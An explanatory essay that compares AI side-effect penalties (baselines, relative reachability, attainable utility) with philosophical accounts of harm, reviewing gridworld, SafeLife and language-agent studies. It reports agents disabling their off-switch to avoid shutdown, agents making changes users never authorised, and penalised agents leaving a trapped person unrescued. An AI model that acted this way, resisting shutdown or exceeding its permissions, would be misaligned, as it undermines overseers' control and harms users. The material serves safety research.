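# Does irreversibility capture harm? AI side-effect penalties compared with philosophical theories of harm

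## What is a side-effect penalty, and what would it mean for one to capture harm?

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes the world in ways its task did not require. In the usual example, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot earns reward only for moving the box, so it takes the shortest path and breaks the vase. A robot cook presents the opposite difficulty, because it has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a broken egg is as permanent as a broken vase. A useful penalty would discourage the first robot from breaking the vase but still let the cook break the eggs.

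*A Causal Analysis of Harm* points out that the rule against causing harm is central to many religions, the Hippocratic Oath and the law. A penalty on irreversible or unnecessary change looks like a way to build part of that rule into a machine without first defining harm. Whether it succeeds depends on what harm is, which philosophers have not settled.

The technical terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An action is what the agent does in one time step, and the reward is a number it receives for taking that action in that state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also assumes a special action called the no-op,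 which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Many penalties rely on the no-op because they compare the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing can be unsafe, though, as when an agent driving a car along a winding road takes the no-op and the car crashes.

### Why designers wanted a general penalty

A designer who foresees that a robot might break the vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on five research problems about accidents in machine learning, pointed out that no designer will think of everything. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption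 elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems, also called for a general heuristic instead of separate rules about vases, scratched furniture and collisions with people. Krakovna and colleagues relate the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify efficiently what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

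Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to expect one penalty to serve for many tasks. First, different tasks often have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, side effects are probably bad on average, because they push the world away from a status quo that may reflect what people want, such as a vase standing where someone chose to put it. This second reason is a statistical claim about places that people have already arranged to suit themselves, so it would carry much less weight in a burning building.

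The simplest side-effect penalty penalizes the agent for the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues rejected this version because it would lead the agent to resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. They suggested instead comparing the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had behaved passively. The state a penalty uses for comparison is its baseline, and much of the later work concerns how to choose one.

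*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2017, written in 2015) considers the problem for far more powerful systems. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or meet the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing her. A list of safety clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone) would have to grow with the system's power. The paper instead proposes subtracting a scaled penalty for impact from the system's goal, with impact measured against a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on.

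An impact penalty needs a definition of impact, and physics doesn't provide a useful one, because everything an AI does or refrains from doing rearranges particles, and the differences compound. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They think this should count as low impact, because any number of trivial things could have swung such an election, so they look for effects that one could predict beforehand. One of their proposals tracks millions or billions of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI if switching it on changes their probabilities.

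*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this line of work, concludes that measuring impact requires specifying what is relevant to humans. It describes a case in which a purely physical measure fails. An AI calculates that its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, so that planetary orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. The conclusion is a considerable concession, because a general penalty was attractive for sparing designers the task of spelling out human values.

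Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a related gap. They want low *negative* impact, but they say that nobody can successfully define the negative impacts in advance, so their penalty falls on good effects too. For example, a low-impact AI asked to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth would decline, because saving the planet would be a large impact. To get around this, they describe two AIs that each supply one coordinate for the laser. Each AI assumes the other is switched off, so neither expects its own output to change anything.

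Krakovna (2018), in a plain-language account published in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption that is "unnecessary for achieving" the agent's objective. By this definition, a vase broken while crossing a room is a side effect, but eggs broken to make an omelette are not. The penalty, however, doesn't test for necessity. It subtracts a scaled amount from the agent's task reward for departing from the baseline, and breaking the eggs can trigger it just as breaking the vase can. The two cases differ in how much task reward the agent gains from the breakage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking either the vase or the eggs loses 5 points, taking the short way across the room gains 1 point, and making an omelette gains 50. The agent would then walk around the vase but break the eggs.

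Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict constraint, because a rule that the starting state must always remain reachable would forbid making the omelette, however high the reward. But a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If the short way across the room saved 6 points, the AI would take it and break the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein guard against this by limiting how much the AI can gain from its task and leaving the penalty unlimited.

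### What a theory of harm has to supply

If Smith breaks Jones's knees with a baseball bat, Smith harms Jones. Gardner starts from this easy case in *What is Harming?* and asks what a theory would need to decide the hard ones. She uses two terms from the philosopher Victor Tadros. The "currency" of harm is whatever a harmful act interferes with, and its "measure" is the relation between the act and the loss. She argues that the currency is well-being, meaning how well things go for the person.

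Four components follow from this. The first is a subject, someone whose life can go better or worse. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, follows the philosopher Ben Bradley in holding that a theory should leave room for subjects other than healthy adult humans, and he is sure that mice can suffer harm. The second is a way of saying how well off the subject is. The third is a point of comparison, or a reason for doing without one. The fourth is a link between the subject's condition and the act. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates this link from the other components using a case in which Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. Whether Bob is in a harmed state is a different question from whether Ann brought it about. Philosophers disagree about whether the link has to be causal, as Gardner believes, or whether it is enough that Bob would have been better off without the throw.

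Side-effect penalties compare outcomes with a baseline, and some baselines also tie the change to the agent by subtracting what would have happened without it. But the penalties generally don't identify anyone who is harmed. A penalty on lost options or displaced objects is the same whether the room belongs to a family or has stood empty for a century. Armstrong and Levinstein come closest to filling this gap when they suggest checking the AI's expected effect on a large collection of utility functions, chosen to include more or less everything humans may care about. This adds something like a measure of what matters to people, but it still doesn't distinguish whose life has changed, and it treats a gain the same as a loss of equal size.

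"Harm" can also mean either harm in one respect, which philosophers call "pro tanto" harm, or harm overall. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says that surgery that saves a patient's life is harmful in one respect, because it is invasive, but beneficial overall, because she would otherwise have died. Harm in one respect matters even when the surgeon was right to operate, because the wound is still a reason to develop a less invasive treatment. Writers do not always use a given theory to explain the same sense of harm. Hanna treats the view that harm is being worse off than one would have been as an account of overall harm, while *What it means for an event to harm* treats it as an account of harm in one respect.

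The surgeon's trade-off resembles the cook's, since both accept a permanent loss for the sake of something better. But the patient who bears the wound also gets the extra years, which is why the operation does not harm her overall. An agent that weighs task reward against a penalty adds up gains and losses across the whole world, so the reward may reflect its owner's wishes while the loss falls on a neighbour. The total can therefore be favourable even if the neighbour is harmed overall.

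Harm is also different from wrongdoing. A falling boulder injures a hiker just as badly whether or not someone pushed it, and Hanna, again following Bradley, concludes that the pusher's intentions affect blame but not the amount of harm. Justified self-defence can harm an attacker without wronging him. Conversely, Gardner thinks that someone who scratches your car door where nobody ever finds the scratch may wrong you but does not harm you. Rabenberg thinks that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed a little whether or not a thief took it, though a theft would also wrong her.

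Some legal philosophers build wrongness into the definition of harm. In the sense that interested Joel Feinberg, only setbacks to a person's interests that are also wrongs count as harms. The non-moral sense suits this comparison better, because a penalty computed from states of the world contains no judgement about rights or blame. Breaking a vase damages an object, but on Gardner's view it harms someone only if the loss makes somebody's life go worse.

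The theories of harm relevant to this comparison fall into three families. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. On the temporal account, suffering harm means becoming worse off than one was before. On the non-comparative account, harming someone means causing her to be in a bad state, such as pain or injury, whatever state she would otherwise have been in. On all three accounts, breaking Jones's knees is a harm, provided that nobody else was about to break them.

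### How a penalty and harm can come apart

Philosophers test theories of harm against cases. Johansson and Risberg say in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that a theory should neither overgenerate nor undergenerate harm. For instance, it should not imply that a glass of water is harmful, or that killing someone normally does not harm them. The same test works on a side-effect penalty, but a penalty also assigns a size to what it detects.

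A penalty can apply to effects that are not harmful, as with the eggs. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge the general point when they write that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it".

A side-effect penalty can also miss harm. Krakovna concedes that people may care about some effects that take away no future options. And when the penalty compares an action with doing nothing (the no-op), the agent isn't penalized for harm that inaction would also have caused. For example, the agent on the winding road can spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because doing nothing would have led to a crash that spilled it too.

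Finally, a penalty can rank harms wrongly. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings, measured by empowerment, which is how precisely the agent's actions control what happens next, in bits of information. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes scores at most one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. Yet the score reaches its maximum if someone merely sits in a corner writing down everything the agent does. A subtler ranking error occurs when a penalty is as large for an improvement as for equivalent damage. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) observes that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing benefits of comparable or even greater size.

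All these verdicts presuppose some view of harm, which complicates the test. If a mismatch appears under every family of theory, it is strong evidence that the penalty doesn't measure harm. A mismatch that appears only under the temporal account might be equally good evidence against that account. Bradley has proposed that moral theory give up the notion of harm altogether, though Johansson and Risberg think he gave up on it too early. If Bradley is right, a penalty's failure to match harm would matter less than its failure to match whatever replaces harm.

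A penalty may also be a good guide to action even if it fails as a definition of harm, just as a smoke alarm is useful even if it sometimes goes off over burnt toast. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding damage to other people's interests, and expected even a good penalty to supplement careful design and extensive testing. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on which mistakes it makes and how serious they are. A needless detour around an unwanted vase wastes a few seconds, but an agent has no reason to avoid causing an injury that the penalty doesn't count.

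## How do the penalties work?

A designer builds a side-effect penalty from two parts. One is the baseline, and the other is a measure of deviation, which puts a number on how far the actual state has moved from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues, who proposed this division, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has just reached, s′ is the baseline state at that moment, and d(s; s′) is the deviation between them. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is zero the agent ignores side effects, and if β is very large it may do nothing at all.

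The baseline need not be a good state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers in this literature use the baseline to measure an agent's impact, not to judge its performance. If a house would have burned down without the robot, the inaction baseline includes the burnt house.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline sets s′ to the state of the world when the agent began. As Amodei and colleagues warned, this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this "interference" and illustrate it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish travels along the belt towards a customer, who will eat it when it reaches the end. Nobody can restore an eaten dish, so the agent takes it off the belt before the customer gets it.

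The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had taken the no-op at every step. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by removing it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break, a fault called offsetting.

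*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive to offset. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent then receives a single penalty for lifting the vase, at the same step that earns the reward. One step later, the vase is off the belt in both the actual and baseline states, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

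Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world came to suit people. A designer who uses the starting-state baseline assumes that things were in good order when the agent arrived. With the inaction baseline, the designer assumes that processes already under way will lead to good order if the agent doesn't interfere. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the designer assumes that those processes, including other people's actions, keep adjusting to what the agent does. The starting-state baseline resembles the temporal account of harm, and the two inaction baselines resemble the counterfactual comparative account.

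### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and "max" means that the agent follows the best available policy, or rule for choosing actions. The discount factor γ makes distant states count as less reachable. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, which is the undiscounted case, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever arriving.

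Unreachability is then 1 − R(s; s′). The undiscounted version penalises only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also adds a small penalty for changes that take time to reverse. Both versions reach their maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so once it has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more. The technical name for this is magnitude insensitivity, and Krakovna calls it the "what the hell effect".

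Relative reachability considers every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Each x contributes the amount by which it is harder to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state, or zero if it is easier to reach. The penalty is the average of these amounts.

Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the penalty is the average change in how much reward the agent could collect under each:

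d(s; s′) = (1/|ℛ|) · Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

Here |ℛ| is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and V(s) is the highest total reward an agent starting in state s could collect under one of them, with later rewards discounted. The argument for using random goals is that different goals tend to depend on the same things. Spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine rules out many kinds of product. Such damage probably also affects the objective that the designers want but failed to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore usually stay able to pursue the intended one.

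Turner and colleagues call this method attainable utility preservation. They also divide the penalty by the total auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after a no-op, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. In their test environments, the agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal, but this ended the episode, so it could collect no more auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, and the agent never finished when the penalty's weight was above 1.

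### A world of vases

The following example extends a two-vase calculation by Krakovna and colleagues to show how the measures respond to increasing damage. Suppose the world contains only n vases, which the agent can break but not mend. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 2ⁿ possible states. The agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole, but once k vases are broken, it can reach only the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states in which those k vases stay broken.

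With a baseline in which every vase is whole, undiscounted unreachability is 1 whether the agent has broken one vase or all of them. Undiscounted relative reachability is the share of states that the agent has lost:

(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125, so each vase adds half as much as the one before. The formula doesn't include the number of vases in the room, so breaking the only vase in the world adds the same penalty as breaking the first of a hundred.

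The total therefore never reaches 1, so an agent that plans ahead can have reason to break every vase in a room if there are enough of them. Suppose β is 10, and the agent gains 1 point for each vase it breaks and is penalized once for each. In a room with nine vases, breaking them all would gain 9 points and incur a penalty of about 9.98, so the agent leaves them alone. In a room with ten, breaking them all would gain 10 points and incur a penalty of about 9.99, so it breaks them all. If each vase belonged to a different person, the tenth owner would lose as much as the first, but the tenth vase would add only about one five-hundredth as much to the penalty as the first.

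The calculation also gives very different losses the same penalty. If the state also recorded whether a hospital was standing, as another independent yes-or-no fact, burning the hospital down would be penalised as much as breaking a vase, because either event rules out half the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, since people care about some possibilities much more than others. Weights could correct the ranking, but they would bring back the value judgements that a general penalty was supposed to avoid.

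The two-vase calculation for relative reachability shows that gains do not cancel losses. Suppose the agent has broken the left vase, whereas in the baseline world the right vase is broken. Two states are reachable in each world, so a simple count of options would show no loss. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the right vase is broken. A penalty on lost empowerment can miss a swap like this. If an agent saved the sushi and put a vase on the belt in its place, it might have as much control over the future as before, and it would then receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

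### Should gains count too?

Relative reachability, as defined above, penalises only decreases, while attainable utility penalises changes in either direction. This choice is independent of the rest of the formula, so designers can use either option with either measure.

Turner and colleagues defend penalising increases in what an agent can achieve, as well as decreases, with the case of an agent that people are about to switch off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything. If it disables the switch, it will be able to achieve far more than in the baseline, so a penalty on decreases alone would not apply. A penalty on all changes gives the agent a reason to accept the shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty also discourages the agent from making desirable changes. The reason for penalising increases is to keep the agent under control, since an improvement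 is not normally a harm. A penalty on decreases alone is therefore closer to the ordinary idea of harm.

### Delayed effects

A penalty that uses the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later. From then on it will break whatever the agent does, so when it lands, the vase is broken in the baseline too. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. Starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, a model simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and the penalty compares the two simulated futures. Krakovna and colleagues average the comparison over all future steps, with less weight on later ones. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after it.

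Rollouts can greatly change the size of the penalty. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and whose only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the next step. With a rollout, disabling the switch is compared with actually being off, and the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

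But rollouts don't solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. Once it opens the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close it, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing, and so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

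The plain inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because if the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase whole. Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting. The team had favoured the stepwise baseline in the earlier work, but in 2020 they therefore recommended the inaction baseline. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, they suggested rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of for lifting the vase. That solution relies on the designer to describe the task well.

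### The first experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these choices in 2018 and extended the tests in a 2019 revision. They used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each state and updates it after every move. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all over the last 1,000. The team averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

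Each board also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well the agent did what the designer wanted. The score was scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty, the team tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score over the last 100 episodes.

| Gridworld | Fault | Penalties that produced it | Penalties that avoided it |
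|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interference | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline | All measures with either inaction baseline; unreachability with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase on a belt | Offsetting | With the inaction baseline: discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, and any penalty on all changes | All measures with the starting-state or stepwise baseline; with the inaction baseline, undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted relative reachability on decreases only |
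| Box | Magnitude insensitivity | Unreachability with every baseline | Relative reachability and attainable utility with every baseline |
| Off-switch | Disabling the switch | With the inaction baseline: relative reachability and attainable utility on decreases only | All measures with the starting-state baseline; with the inaction baseline, unreachability and penalties on all changes |

Some of these successes had uninteresting causes. The agent with the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline left the sushi alone only because the starting state became unreachable whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect its choices. In the vase world, agents with undiscounted penalties on decreases avoided offsetting because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty to offset. Attainable utility on decreases gave mixed results there,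 which the team attributed to incomplete learning. They had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline.

The box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows most clearly why relative reachability is an improvement. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route the agent pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and on a slightly longer route the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. Both routes make the exact starting position unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 either way, and the agent takes the short route. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because a box stuck there rules out every state in which it is somewhere else.

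These experiments were a proof of concept. The agent had a perfect simulator for the effects of doing nothing, and the method computed reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. The choice of β also relied on a score for the right behaviour, which designers would not have in a real deployment. In the sushi and belt worlds, an agent with no penalty already behaved well, scoring 0.8 and 0.98, so these worlds test whether a penalty causes problems but provide little evidence about whether it prevents them.

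Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary reward functions. Their full method, with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes, produced the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed in two, disabling the off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to their choice of baseline and penalty, and expected relative reachability to pass in all five gridworlds if it adopted both. A version of their method that learned without a model of the environment, and so could not use rollouts, still disabled the off-switch.

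On one of the five boards, a person walked back and forth and disappeared from the board if the agent bumped into him. The penalized agent went around him. Nothing in the penalty represented injury, and the auxiliary rewards were random. The agent avoided the person because a collision would have changed what it could achieve later, which is also why it avoided pushing a crate into a corner.

### Penalties from future tasks

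Krakovna and colleagues (2020) also tried to give the penalties a firmer foundation. They started from one reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward based on how well it could perform a future task, averaged over many possible tasks. In the simplest version, each task is to reach a particular state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and a goal N steps away is worth γᴺ. Rewarding reversibility is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the starting state.

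On its own, this reward leads to interference. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent has an incentive to take it away, because a future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere as existing when, with the task reward removed and only the extra reward left, any policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In their two-state example, the world moves permanently from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has an incentive to prevent the change unless future tasks are at least a hundred times as likely to need the second state as the first.

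They fix this by imagining a second agent that starts the future task from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal, so a goal is worth γ raised to the larger of the two distances. An option that would have disappeared anyway is then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In a world without chance events, this gives exactly the same incentives as relative reachability, and the team proved that no policy gets more of the extra reward than the baseline policy.

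Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose someone walks into the room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it would need to know what was going to happen on this particular occasion, not just the average over all occasions. Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to implement this outside a simulator.

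The experiments used the largest β that still let the agent finish its task, a choice that does not require a hidden score. A reward for reversibility failed whenever the task required something irreversible. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, for example, collecting a coin was irreversible, so the agent could no longer earn the reward and pushed both boxes into positions from which it couldn't recover them. The exact version of the future-tasks reward caused no side effects there, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle three boxes and caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

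### Larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and stated that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed further research before they could be used in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and might destroy green patterns that carry no reward.

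Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to the game SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a network to compress images of the game into one number and used that number as the reward, although it had no obvious meaning. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have existed without the agent.

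In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the attainable utility penalty earned 111% of the reward of PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no penalty, and caused 39% as many side effects. In the three tasks without random cells, it caused 28% as many side effects as PPO in the easiest building task, 63% in a harder one, and about 75% in a task that involved removing cells. Another agent received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. It caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent in two of the tasks without random cells, but earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

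Turner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a reversible change can alter attainable utility. If an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the attainable value of any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With their discount factor γ of 0.97, a change that takes one step to make and one to undo can alter the value by at most 1, while a permanent change can alter it by up to about 33. The penalty is therefore always small for changes that are easy to reverse.

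The researchers could not explain why the method did worse in SafeLife with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, when more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. The method succeeded at protecting green cells, which stand in for whatever people want to preserve. This is good evidence that the method can keep an agent from disrupting patterns the agent was never told about, in a world far too large for the original calculations. It is weaker evidence about harm, because nobody in SafeLife can be made better or worse off.

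### Work since 2025

More recent research has applied the same ideas to agents that have incomplete information or work with language. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world. The penalty compares what the agent expects to be achievable, given its beliefs, before and after an action. Low impact ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. No amount of task reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for a side effect, whereas the agent that Krakovna and colleagues describe would break eggs for a large enough reward. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments. In its basic one-step model, doing nothing leaves the world as it was, so the starting-state and inaction baselines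 are the same and the difficulties with sushi and conveyor belts can't arise.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models, for which nobody can compute attainable utilities exactly. Several weaker models score each action the main model might take, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The weight of the penalty rises after a violation and falls otherwise, so that the long-run violation rate settles at a level the user chooses. In a text-based adventure game, an unconstrained model had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% with no loss of reward. With a target of 5%, it fell to 6.2%, but the average reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5.

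This system uses the same calculation as attainable utility preservation but is not neutral about values. Overman and Bayati assigned the five overseers subjects such as preventing harm, honesty and fairness, and used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. The system therefore reduces harm to the extent that the overseers can already recognise it.

Researchers who study language-model agents doing office work often replace the baseline with a list of permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and counted every change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In one task, the user asked the agent to forward an email from Alice, but two of her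 emails had the same subject, and some agents picked one without asking. The benchmark measures whether an agent kept to its permissions, not how much harm it did, so forwarding the wrong email counts the same whether the result is harmless or seriously harmful.

This newer work still uses reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how developers can label an agent's tools as read-only or destructive. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents avoid reading information when reading it would remove an option they need later. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing agents' risks, combines the two parts of the older penalties in one definition. An action has a side effect if it changes something like a financial ledger or a legal commitment compared with a no-op, and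 the agent cannot undo the change cheaply and quickly by itself. A contract fixes the no-op in advance so that an operator cannot choose a default that makes the agent's actions look harmless.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a penalty is the only safeguard and a person needs help. Its experiment is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent had to reach a goal, and its penalty compared each action with doing nothing, using random reward functions. In one version, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the shortest path. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past and accidentally freed the person 98.7% of the time. With the penalty, it preserved 99.7% of the vats and rescued the person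 in 0.3% of episodes. The agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving the person inside, since he would also have stayed there if it had done nothing. It resumed the rescues only when Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated by imagining itself in that person's place.

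## Is harm being worse off than one would have been?

The penalised agent that walked past the water vat left the person inside no worse off than if it had done nothing, but far worse off than if it had smashed the vat. On the counterfactual comparative account, whether the agent harmed him depends on whether he would have been better off if it had not walked past. Philosophers usually explain "would have been" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. Hanna compares how well off the subject is as a result of the event with how well off she is in the closest world without it, meaning the one most similar to ours. The size of the harm is the difference between the two.

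The account is simple, and it explains how death can harm someone even if being dead feels like nothing. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives the example of a fatal accident tomorrow, which harms you if the rest of your life would have been mostly good. By the same reasoning, death can benefit someone. The account also seems to fit any theory of what makes a life go well, whether pleasure, satisfied desires or something else. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, lists this neutrality among the main reasons the account is popular, though she thinks the account only appears neutral.

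Joel Feinberg, Justin Klocksiem, Hanna and Neil Feit have developed or defended versions of the account. Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections, mainly by arguing that claims about what would have happened vary with context. Bradley believes the account fails but still regards it as the most promising one available.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

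Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. If an agent takes some action and the outcome is y, the harm done is

h = Σ P(y\*) · max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here U is how good an outcome is for the person affected, and each y\* is an outcome that might have followed if the agent had taken a default action instead. P(y\*) is its probability, given everything that did happen. Because of the "max", only outcomes in which she would have been better off add to the harm. Swapping the two U terms gives the formula for benefit.

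Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so again 80% survive. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1.

To calculate the harm, they assume three independent facts about patients. Half are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust. She would have died untreated too, so treatment 1 harms nobody. A patient on treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, however robust she is. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient is both allergic and robust,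 which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Out of every 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
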